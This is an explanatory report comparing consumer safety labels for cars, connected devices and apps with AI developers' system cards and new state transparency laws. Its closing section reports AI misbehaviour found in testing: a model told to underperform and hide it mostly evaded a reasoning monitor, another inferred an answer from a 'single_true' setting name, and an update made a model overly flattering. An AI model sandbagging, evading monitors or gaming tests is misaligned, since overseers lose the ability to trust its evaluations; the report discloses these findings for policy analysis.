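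Designing to a test can improve safety. A stronger driver's side protects real drivers, and Kahane found that scores from one specific kind of crash predicted survival in head-on collisions at many speeds and angles. Lie and Tingvall found no evidence for critics' worry that cars built for severe tests would be worse in milder crashes, although their method couldn't cover the mildest impacts. The harm in designing to a test comes from the dangers that the test leaves out. A rater can reduce that harm by changing the test without warning, which would be easier with a chatbot than with a car.

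### People outside the car

For most of their history, NHTSA's ratings covered only the safety of people inside the car. A softer bonnet might save a pedestrian's life, but it doesn't protect the driver who pays for it. Pedestrian safety is therefore an externality, which even well-informed buyers may ignore.

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) reports that between 2001 and 2021, annual deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51 per cent, from 4,901 to 7,388. The ratings did not necessarily cause these trends, since heavier vehicles or distracted drivers could also have raised pedestrian deaths. But the ratings gave carmakers a reason to protect occupants and no such reason to protect pedestrians.

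Europe started much earlier. Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian protection since 1997 (Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues, *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*). At first it gave pedestrian protection separate stars, so buyers who cared only about their own families could look at the occupant stars and ignore the rest. In 2009 it replaced the separate stars with one overall rating, which it justified as the simplest and clearest advice for consumers (Euro NCAP, 2008).

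The single rating also gives buyers who care only about their own safety a reason to reward pedestrian protection. If a car needs a good pedestrian score to earn five stars, a buyer who wants five stars for her own sake also pays for the softer bonnet. This works only if the pedestrian score has enough weight that a maker can't offset a dangerous bonnet with more protection for the driver.

There is some evidence that cars with better pedestrian scores injure pedestrians less severely. Strandroth and colleagues found that, on roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, pedestrians hit by medium-scoring cars had a 17 per cent lower risk of at least slight permanent impairment than those hit by low-scoring cars, and a 38 per cent lower risk of more serious impairment. They found no significant difference on faster roads. The study did not include high-scoring cars because too few had hit pedestrians.

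In the US, NHTSA planned a pedestrian rating in 2015, and a 2021 law required the programme to cover people outside the car. The agency settled the details in November 2024 and meant to begin with 2026 models, but then delayed the start until the 2027 model year. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a group representing nearly all the major carmakers had complained that NHTSA hadn't published the test procedures.

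NHTSA took most of its pedestrian test from Euro NCAP. Testers launch models of an adult's head, a child's head and parts of a leg at the front of the car to simulate it hitting a pedestrian at 25 mph. The head and leg tests are worth 18 points each, and a car passes with 21.6 points, or 60 per cent of the total. A car with full marks on the head tests therefore needs only 3.6 points on the leg tests. NHTSA plans to replace the pass mark with a comparative rating eventually, but for now a car that barely passes gets the same result as one with a perfect score.

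NHTSA also relies on carmakers more than it does for its traditional crash tests. A carmaker submits its own results, some of which can come from computer simulations if it has physical tests to back them up. The agency then buys some of the car models and repeats part of the testing. Only some results are ever verified, but a carmaker can't know in advance which ones.

On 18 September 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced that 102 models from 10 makers had passed. A yellow box on the ratings website shows whether each model passed, failed, has a result pending, or has no result because the maker hasn't submitted one. Shoppers can at least see when a maker hasn't disclosed a result, whereas diners in Los Angeles often couldn't tell when a restaurant's grade card was missing.

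But the box does not affect the star rating. NHTSA's *More Stars. Safer Cars* defines the overall rating as the risk of injury to someone in the vehicle, so a car can fail the pedestrian test and still get five stars. IIHS gives carmakers a stronger incentive to protect pedestrians, at least by preventing crashes with them. According to *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car cannot win either IIHS award this year without at least an acceptable result in a pedestrian crash prevention test.

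## Security labels on connected devices and privacy labels on apps

The new US pedestrian rating for cars relies mostly on results that carmakers submit, and the government repeats only some of the tests. Labels on digital products range from fully tested to not checked at all. A laboratory must examine a smart lock before the lock can earn either of the top two ratings on Singapore's security label, while app developers fill in their own privacy labels on Apple's App Store.

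Security labels cover household devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, door locks and baby monitors, often called the Internet of Things (IoT). Buyers can rarely judge the security of these devices even after years of use, because a hacked camera usually keeps working. A hacked device can also be used to harm people other than its owner. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over home routers and cameras and used them to flood internet services with traffic. Much of the internet became inaccessible on the US East Coast, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. Buyers have less reason to pay for protection against attacks on other people than for protection against someone spying through their own camera.

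### Singapore's four levels

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020 for Wi-Fi routers and smart home hubs, and later extended it to all consumer devices. The Cyber Security Agency explains that manufacturers had put features, low cost and speed to market ahead of security, and that customers couldn't easily find out how secure a device was. The agency hoped that a label would make secure products stand out and give manufacturers a reason to make more of them.

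The scheme has four levels, and a device must pass the lower ones before it can reach the higher ones. The table summarises the requirements in the agency's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*.

| Level | What the level adds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No shared default password, available security updates, and a way for outsiders to report flaws | The manufacturer's declaration |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European standard for consumer devices | The manufacturer's declaration |
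| 3 | Secure development practices, and software without known critical flaws or malware | A laboratory scans the software |
| 4 | Basic resistance to common attacks | A laboratory tries to break in |

Even level 1 would stop some serious attacks. Mirai, for example, spread by trying a short list of factory passwords, which worked because manufacturers had shipped thousands of devices with the same password. But the laboratory's scan at level 3 looks only for known weaknesses, and a device that survives common attacks at level 4 may not survive a skilled and patient attacker.

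The label shows buyers a registration number and one asterisk for each level, according to the agency's *CLS(IoT) for Consumers*. The evidence required changes sharply between levels two and three, although the asterisks make the levels look like equal steps. The first two levels are based on manufacturers' own declarations, according to an interview in Cybersecurity Magazine. Shoppers who assume that the government has tested a labelled device would therefore be wrong about most of the devices they are likely to see.

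A label lasts for as long as the manufacturer provides security updates, up to three years, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore announces IoT cybersecurity labeling scheme*. At launch, Digital Watch described level 2 as a sign that the manufacturer had developed the product with security in mind from the start. The agency now asks for those development practices at level 3 and bases level 2 on the European standard. Two asterisks on an early label therefore meant something different from two asterisks today, although the expiry date limits the confusion.

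About 870 products had earned a label by mid-February 2026, the Malay-language newspaper Berita Harian reported in *S’pura perketat keselamatan siber ‘router’ kediaman jelang akhir 2027*. Singapore requires every home router on sale to meet level 1, so this total doesn't show how many manufacturers expected the label to attract customers. Routers made up 49 per cent of devices in the scheme, and level 1 about 82 per cent of applications, according to slides from a meeting of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2023). Most manufacturers seem to have done the minimum, either because the law required no more or because they didn't expect buyers to reward a higher level.

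Singapore is relying less on buyers. It plans to make level 2 compulsory for home routers by the end of 2027 and may do the same for internet-connected cameras, which criminals have used to film people at home and blackmail them. According to Young (2026), in *Budget 2026*, level 2 will require router makers to protect communications and stored data better. A minimum standard protects people who have never noticed the label. But unless the agency also changes how it assesses level 2, it will still rely on manufacturers' own claims that they comply.

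There is little evidence on whether the scheme has made devices safer. The number of infected systems that the agency detected in Singapore rose from 117,300 in 2024 to 284,300 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Systems infected by malware in S’pore more than double in 2025*. Part of the rise came from better detection, and the count includes computers and servers, which the scheme doesn't cover. A better test would compare infection rates for labelled and unlabelled cameras of the same age and price. Even that comparison could mislead, because manufacturers that already took security seriously may be more likely to apply for labels.

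### Recognition abroad

Singapore accepts some foreign labelling schemes as equivalent to levels of its own security label, so that manufacturers selling the same camera in several countries can avoid paying for repeated tests.

| Foreign scheme | Equivalent level in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the UK's product security law | 1 |
| Germany's IT Security Label | 2 |
| Finland's Cybersecurity Label | 3 |
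| Korea's IoT certificate, Basic level | 3 |

Finland, Germany and Korea also accept Singapore's labels at the matching level or above. However, a label obtained through recognition can't be used to obtain another country's label. In the Cyber Security Agency's example, a manufacturer that gets Singapore's label based on its Finnish one can't then use Singapore's label to apply for Germany's. This rule seems sensible, since otherwise manufacturers could get a label from the most lenient country and use it to obtain the others.

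Agreeing on which levels are equivalent can be difficult even when two schemes look alike. Korea requires laboratory testing at all three of its levels, while Singapore requires it only from level 3. A buyer would need to know this to understand why Korea's middle level matches three of Singapore's four asterisks.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States decided to require laboratory tests for every label. By late November 2026, more than three years after announcing its scheme, it had not labeled any products.

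The Biden administration announced the US Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023 as a voluntary label for connected household devices. It wanted the mark to do for security what the Energy Star label does for energy efficiency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the label's framework in March 2024. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) describes a label with the mark and a QR code that links to a public registry with more detailed and up-to-date information.

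The FCC owns the scheme, but private companies called label administrators will decide which products qualify. One of them, the lead administrator, also recommends the security standards and test procedures. The FCC first gave this role to UL Solutions, an American product-testing company. The White House launched the scheme in January 2025.

In June 2025 the FCC paused the scheme and began investigating UL Solutions' ties to China, including a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in the country. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026), the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wanted an administrator that was "pretty clean" of such ties. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, thought the FCC could have dealt with the problem without stopping the scheme. UL Solutions resigned in December, four months after another administrator,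 CTIA Certification, left.

The FCC didn't appoint a replacement until April 2026, when it selected the ioXt Alliance, an American nonprofit that certifies the security of connected devices (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). In August the FCC conditionally approved two more administrators. According to its notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), a conditionally approved administrator can't let anyone use the label until it signs a trademark agreement and obtains accreditation for the scheme's standards, which the FCC hasn't adopted.

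The ioXt Alliance released proposed standards and test procedures on 26 October 2026. The next day, the FCC invited comments on the label's design, on renewals and on checks of products already on sale, later setting a deadline of 23 December. It will hold a separate consultation on the standards. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, hopes to see labelled products in shops within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

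As Hunter explains in *Understanding compliance FCC's final rule on IoT cybersecurity labeling*, an executive order of June 2025 directed agencies to require the mark on consumer devices that the federal government buys from January 2027. The government is a large and well-informed buyer, so this could have given manufacturers a strong reason to apply, but no device is likely to carry the mark by then.

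The delay was about who should run the scheme, and nobody had shown that the tests didn't work. But a verified label always depends on an organisation to check it, and the scheme may have to stop if customers or politicians lose trust in that organisation. A developer can complete a self-reported label without waiting for an administrator.

### Who pays for the check, and what the buyer sees

The FCC isn't contributing any money, so manufacturers will pay the Cyber Trust Mark's administrators. The FCC has asked whether there are enough administrators for competition to keep fees down, according to Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). Competition could also encourage leniency if manufacturers can switch administrators when they expect a rejection. Inspectors in Los Angeles seem to have been generous with restaurants that would otherwise have just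 missed an A, even though restaurants couldn't choose their inspectors.

One protection is to buy labelled products from ordinary shops and test them again. The FCC proposes to require this and would order extra checks after a reported hack. It is considering more frequent checks for cameras, baby monitors and products for children. Administrators would do the routine checks, so they might have to admit approving a bad product. An outside laboratory would have less reason to overlook the mistake.

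Manufacturers may have a legal reason to avoid the mark. The FCC decided not to protect participants from lawsuits under state law, so a customer whose camera is hacked could argue that the label misled her. Legal 500 warns manufacturers to weigh this risk against the possible gain in sales. Some careful manufacturers may stay out as a result, though the legal risk is greater for careless ones that put a false claim on the box.

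In an interview in *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026), Grace Burkard of the ioXt Alliance describes the mark as a simple yes or no. This is easier to understand than a row of asterisks, but it gives manufacturers no reason to do better than a pass, much as carmakers had nothing further to gain once nearly every model had five stars. The FCC has not quite settled on a yes-or-no mark, since its sample labels include a "Level 1" and a proposed supplementary "Level 2".

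A shopper has to scan the QR code to learn how long the manufacturer will keep fixing security flaws, because the mark itself doesn't show this. That period may matter more than how well the device did in a test. Consumer Reports (2023), the American product-testing organisation, had asked for it to appear on the box and wherever people buy the product. Evidence from Yelp supports that request, since diners reacted more to a restaurant's poor hygiene score when it came with a prominent warning.

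### What people say they would pay

No American shopper has yet seen the mark on a product, so experiments are the best available guide to how much shoppers might value it. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) ran a choice experiment with UK consumers. Participants chose between imaginary versions of products such as smart televisions and security cameras. The versions differed in price, functions and security label, and the labels came in several formats, including a graded scale and a seal of approval.

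Researchers usually analyse such choices by assigning each product a score. In a simple version,

score = *a* × label − *b* × price,

where *label* is 1 if the product has the label and 0 if it doesn't. The estimates of *a* and *b* are the ones that best explain people's choices, and the label is worth *a*/*b*. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.02 per pound. The label is then worth £30. At equal prices, a standard version of the model predicts that about 65 per cent of people would choose the labelled camera over an otherwise identical one without a label. If the labelled camera cost £30 more, they would divide equally. (These figures are invented.)

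Johnson and colleagues found that labels affected people's choices, and that people were generally willing to pay about as much for better security as for better functionality. This suggests that a lack of information could explain some of the weak demand for secure devices. Manufacturers will invest in features rather than security if buyers value the two about equally but can see only the features.

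A graded label identifies the worst products as well as the best, whereas a seal of approval leaves buyers to guess why a product doesn't have one. Diners in Los Angeles County mostly didn't assume the worst when a restaurant displayed no hygiene card, so buyers may not assume the worst of a camera without a seal.

Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) tried to get closer to real purchases in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* They recruited 180 people online and measured how much more participants would pay for each of five security and privacy features, shown separately or together on a label. The study was incentive-compatible, meaning participants did best by answering truthfully. Researchers usually achieve this by carrying out some of the choices for real, so anyone who exaggerates may have to pay the price they named.

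Participants were willing to pay significantly more for better security and privacy. They paid the largest premium for a device whose maker removed identifying details from the data it stored online. They placed the least value on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, mainly because it is inconvenient. Security experts value this feature highly, so informed customers may pay more for the protections that are easiest to use than for those that prevent the most attacks. Chatbot users' complaints about refusals suggest a similar problem for AI developers.

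### Why people may pay less in a shop

People answering a hypothetical question can overstate what they would pay for security because they don't have to spend the money. They may also want to seem responsible about security. Real payments reduce both problems, which makes the study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues more convincing than an ordinary survey.

Even when participants pay with real money, an experiment differs from a shop. Participants are shown the label, and the products differ in only a few other ways. Shoppers also compare brands, reviews, sizes and delivery dates, and may never look at the label. If 20 per cent of shoppers notice a label and value it at £30, and the rest ignore it, its average value across all shoppers is only £6. A manufacturer that spent £10 per device on better security and raised the price by that average would not recover the cost.

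Participants may also believe the label because researchers have told them what it means. In a shop, the same people might wonder who awarded it or take it for decoration. Demand could start low and grow as people became familiar with the label, which would make early sales a poor guide to its eventual effect.

Burkard nevertheless tells manufacturers that Americans are willing to pay more for stronger protection, and the ioXt Alliance has an interest in persuading manufacturers to apply. The evidence supports only the claim that some people will pay more if they notice and believe the label. Researchers also know little about how to run such schemes. In a survey paper, Emami-Naeini, Cobb and a colleague at the University of Illinois note that governments have introduced labels without evidence-based guidance on their design or the rules for awarding them.

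### Apple's self-declared privacy labels

Apple's privacy labels have reached far more people than any device security label. Since December 2020, developers submitting a new app or an update to the App Store have had to fill in a form listing the types of data the app collects, such as location or contacts, and why it collects each type. They also report whether the data is linked to the user's identity and whether anyone uses it to track the user across other companies' apps and websites. The store turns the answers into a short label on the app's page.

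Apple's privacy label covers information that was previously scattered through long privacy policies, and it uses the same headings for every app. It is free for the user and cheap for the developer. But Apple stated on the labels that it had not verified the information.

In January 2021, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested some of the labels for *I checked Apple's new privacy "nutrition labels." Many were false*. He used software that showed where apps on his iPhone were sending data. Of about two dozen apps, more than a dozen had misleading or plainly inaccurate labels. The developer of a relaxation game about slime had declared that the app collected no data, but it was sending Facebook, Google and other companies information that could be used to track Fowler's phone.

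Fowler didn't choose the apps at random, so his results don't mean that half of all labels were wrong. Xiao and colleagues (2023) built a tool, Lalaine, that analyses what data an app sends and for what purpose, then compares this with the label. In a much larger check of 5,102 iPhone apps, they found that inaccurate labels were common. Some developers had left out data that their apps collected, and others had misstated what they used the data for.

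Some of these developers may have lied, but others probably didn't know what their own apps were doing. App developers often include code from other companies, for instance to show advertisements, and that code may collect data without their knowledge. Li and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iPhone app developers for *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* and found honest mistakes and misunderstandings. An AI developer filling in a form about its model could make the same kind of mistake. Independent testing might correct such errors where punishing liars would not.

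### Whether users understood the labels

For *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 ordinary iPhone users about the labels. The users found the structure confusing and some terms unfamiliar. Privacy specialists distinguish data "linked to you" from data used "to track you", but many people would use the two phrases interchangeably. Users also couldn't see how the label related to their phone's privacy settings, so those who disliked what they read might not know what to do about it.

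An interview study with 24 people can identify problems but can't show how common they are. These findings still fit a broader criticism by Cranor (2022), a privacy researcher who helped develop the idea of privacy labels and also worked on the interviews. In *Mobile-App Privacy Nutrition Labels Missing Key Ingredients for Success*, she argues that labels could be useful but that the app stores' versions fall short. Shoppers can compare food labels side by side, but someone looking for a weather app that collects little data has to open each app's page in turn and remember its label.

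An app store could let users filter search results by privacy, as online shops let them filter by price. This would help people who never read labels, but it would also make false labels more profitable, because they could move an app ahead of honestly labeled competitors.

### Whether the labels changed what people downloaded

Despite these problems, the labels seem to have affected downloads. Bian, Ma and Tang, in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps, which didn't have Apple's labels. Developers had to provide a label only when they next submitted an update, so apps received labels at different times. After its label appeared, the average iPhone app's weekly downloads fell by 14 per cent relative to the Android version, and its revenue fell by 15 per cent.

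The comparison with Android accounts for apps becoming less popular everywhere, but not for other changes Apple made around the same time. In April 2021, for example, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users, which made it harder to advertise apps to likely customers. Developers could also choose when to submit an update, so apps that got their labels early may have differed from the rest.

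Other results in the study suggest that customers were reacting at least partly to privacy. Downloads fell more for apps that collected more data and for apps that customers could easily replace. Share prices also fell, especially for companies that collected a lot of data, so investors seem to have expected the labels to hurt business. These patterns are hard to explain if nobody looked at the labels, although a long list may have put customers off even if they didn't understand the details.

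The more strongly customers react to an unfavourable label, the more a developer can gain by lying, so accuracy becomes more important. Suppose an app earns $1 million a year and an honest label would reduce its revenue by 15 per cent. A false label then saves the developer $150,000 a year. If the developer has a 5 per cent chance of being caught each year, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million to make honesty more profitable. If automatic checks raised that chance to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over $300,000 would be enough.

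Customers who trust an unchecked label can therefore end up rewarding developers that under-report what they collect. An honest developer loses downloads by declaring its data collection, and some of its customers move to a competitor that collects just as much but doesn't declare it. This is another case of the lemons problem, though here buyers believe the label has informed them.

Apple could cover its whole store quickly because it checked so little. Singapore labelled about 870 products in more than five years, and no product has received the Cyber Trust Mark. Laboratory tests at that pace would leave most apps without labels. Xiao and colleagues' tool shows that software can check thousands of labels, so a store could reserve slower human checks for popular apps and suspicious answers. Developers wouldn't know whether their labels would be checked next, just as carmakers in the US don't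 know whether their pedestrian results will be.

### Labels for software that changes

A car's bonnet stays the same after the crash test unless somebody replaces it, but the software in a camera or phone can change overnight. An update may fix a security flaw, introduce a new one, or start sending data to another company, any of which can make an existing label inaccurate.

A security label goes out of date whether or not the manufacturer updates the device. Even if the software stays the same, attackers keep discovering weaknesses in it, so a camera that passed every test in 2024 may be easy to hack in 2027.

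This problem is unusually severe for chatbots because they run on the developer's computers and users don't install the changes. A label based on tests of GPT-4o in March 2025 would have been wrong for a few days in April, until OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model overly flattering. Since ChatGPT may switch models during a sensitive conversation, a label for one model might not apply to the whole conversation.

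Small risks add up when updates are frequent. Suppose a developer updates its product every month, and each update has a 2 per cent chance of making something on the label untrue. The chance that the label is still accurate is 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent, after one year and 0.98³⁶, or about 48 per cent, after three years, the maximum life of a Singapore security label. These figures are invented for illustration, but a three-year label would be a poor choice for a chatbot updated this often unless someone checked it during that time.

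One solution is to name the tested version on the label. A label for version 4.2 would stay accurate after version 4.3 is released, but it may not help a customer who doesn't know which version she is using. Developers would also need a rule for when a change is large enough to require a new version number. Otherwise a developer could make a major change and keep the old number and test results.

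An expiry date is easier to understand. Singapore's labels expire, and the FCC proposes that manufacturers renew the Cyber Trust Mark every three years. A manufacturer would have to identify what had changed, and an administrator would evaluate the product again, including against any new requirements. Frequent renewals keep labels accurate but cost more, which is harder on small companies. A date printed on the box also doesn't warn owners who have thrown the box away.

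The FCC's QR code sends people to an online registry. If an administrator withdraws a product's approval, the registry can show this immediately, even for devices already in people's homes. But owners have little reason to scan the code again after buying the device, so a warning in its app would probably reach more of them. A live page should also keep a dated record of past entries, or a manufacturer could remove an awkward fact and no one could prove it had been there.

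These methods work better together. The label could show the version and expiry date, and the page could list any changes since then. A serious change, such as an app starting to collect location data, could suspend the label until somebody had checked the change. For minor updates, the manufacturer could run standard tests itself and publish the results, with occasional checks by an outside laboratory.

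Some information on a label goes out of date more slowly because it describes the manufacturer's practices rather than how one version performed. A promise to provide security updates until 2031 still applies after each update, as does a rule that an outside team must test every major release. Customers would still need someone to check that the manufacturer kept its promises, but the label wouldn't need rewriting every month. This is a reason for AI developers to disclose their safety practices as well as test results.

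## Safety documents that AI developers publish

The largest AI developers already publish information about their practices and test results. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card comes out with a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with frameworks, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The frameworks share some features, such as capability thresholds, which are the points at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer adds new protections.

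Few customers will read any of these documents. One card that Anthropic published in June 2026 ran to 319 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than ten hours, and a customer comparing two chatbots would have to read the other developer's card too.

### Two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level in each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at Critical for cyberattacks, High for weapons, and below High for self-improvement.

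A model counts as Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

To test this, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a web browser and an operating system without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts noticed that their copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain extra privileges on the operating system.

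Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, a finding that seems to fit poorly with OpenAI's own results. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification. It then encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored all work in which Astra used tools, and paused projects that didn't meet the new rules.

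Some of the findings in these documents are unflattering. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this on its own. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests, but that is less reassuring if a model can hide what it is doing.

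Anthropic uses different categories. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is only for vetted users.) A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

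Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low". Anthropic had called this risk "very low" until the summer, when it learned how its models had behaved in some cybersecurity tests.

### Why a buyer cannot compare them

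The "Critical" label on one card is about hacking and the "CB-1" label on the other is about weapons, so comparing them doesn't show which product is more dangerous. A customer who sees both might still conclude that Astra is. The table lists the two companies' main conclusions side by side.

| Risk | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a known weapon | High | CB-1 |
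| Helping experts make a new weapon | Below Critical | Below CB-2 |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | At least as capable as earlier Claude models |
| Speeding up AI research | Below High | No lasting doubling of Anthropic's pace |
| Misalignment | Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | Risk of catastrophe "low" |

The first two rows look fairly similar, although the companies word their thresholds differently. In the other rows, the companies answer different questions. OpenAI compares Astra's alignment with that of its previous model, Sol, so a reader would need to know how well aligned Sol was.

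The two companies use some of the same tests but can judge the same score differently. Both use a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent. Anthropic treats a model's score as notable if it matches that average, whereas OpenAI uses a threshold of 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert who beats 80 per cent of the others.

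Even the scores aren't comparable, because models refuse to answer some of the questions and testers count those refusals differently. Astra scored 55.8 per cent with no credit for refusals, and 63.1 per cent when OpenAI counted them as correct answers to avoid underestimating the danger. If OpenAI had left those questions out, the score would have been about 60.2 per cent. SecureBio left them out when it tested an earlier version of Astra, and got 57.8 per cent. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Astra therefore appears to know slightly less virology than Mythos 5.1, about the same amount or clearly more, depending on which score is used.

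Anthropic found that scores on the virology test also depend on the software used to run it. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 under the old version (59 per cent to 56) but lower under the new one (55 to 59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but a customer who saw only one pair of scores could easily think that one model was ahead.

Developers also replace their tests, often for good reasons. In one OpenAI test, the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some versions of the model found a setting with "single_true" in its name and inferred that only one would bind. OpenAI is retiring that test and has dropped some hacking tests that had become too easy. Each change makes the next card more informative about the new model but harder to compare with the last one.

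Some customers will read only the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on the company's own alignment test. Its short safety summary leaves out an unfavourable result from the system card. On coding and computer tasks, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested, at least without the extra safeguards that protect the public version. It also helped with legitimate security work more often.

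### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

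New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as the common elements of all three. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to fulfil them. METR (2025) published an example of a framework that a developer might write under the code, with sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding which are acceptable.

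| Law | Main duties begin | The public gets | Only government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework; a report on each new model | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of risk from the developer's internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Framework and safety information | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act and code | August 2025 | Summaries, where needed to limit risk | Full framework and model reports |
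| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Framework; a report on each new model; redacted audit summaries | Full audit reports; incident reports |

Regulators learn more than customers do. Every three months, a large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that this summary is confidential. The developer must also report a serious incident to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours in ordinary cases.

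Developers can also redact parts of what they publish. SB 53 permits this to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all of its models, is redacted. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, since the full report could help attackers. That seems reasonable, but customers can't tell whether a developer withheld something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

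SB 53 is also of limited use to somebody choosing a chatbot because it deals mainly with catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Bad medical advice given to thousands of people, one at a time, would probably not qualify, though customers have more reason to worry about it.

The law's audience includes policymakers as well as customers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Developers know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own safety measures and asks them to disclose the results, which officials can check.

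### What keeps the statements true

California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Illinois' ban will take effect in January 2027, a year before developers there have to publish their frameworks. In California, the penalty for a false statement is at most $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and customers can't sue.

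The maximum fine of $1 million is very little to a frontier developer. The hypothetical developer that saved $150 million a year by skipping its safety programme could pay the fine 100 times in a year for claiming to run the programme and still keep $50 million of the savings. Bad publicity might cost it more than the fine, but only if someone discovered the lie.

Consumer protection law covers a wider range of claims. The FTC can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. In 2025, for example, it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when tests put the figure at 53 per cent. The agency would find it harder to challenge a vague claim such as "we take safety seriously". It could also have difficulty challenging a false sentence on page 200 of a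 system card, because the company might argue that no customer had relied on it.

Employees are in the best position to notice a false statement. SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers and lets them sue if their employer retaliates. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The law covers those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who learned that the company had skipped a test might not qualify.

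Most claims in system cards are self-declared, but outside testers check some of them. METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and the UK government's AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. These checks are useful but partial. The institute had limited time and couldn't finish testing Astra on tasks it carried out on its own, and Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself.

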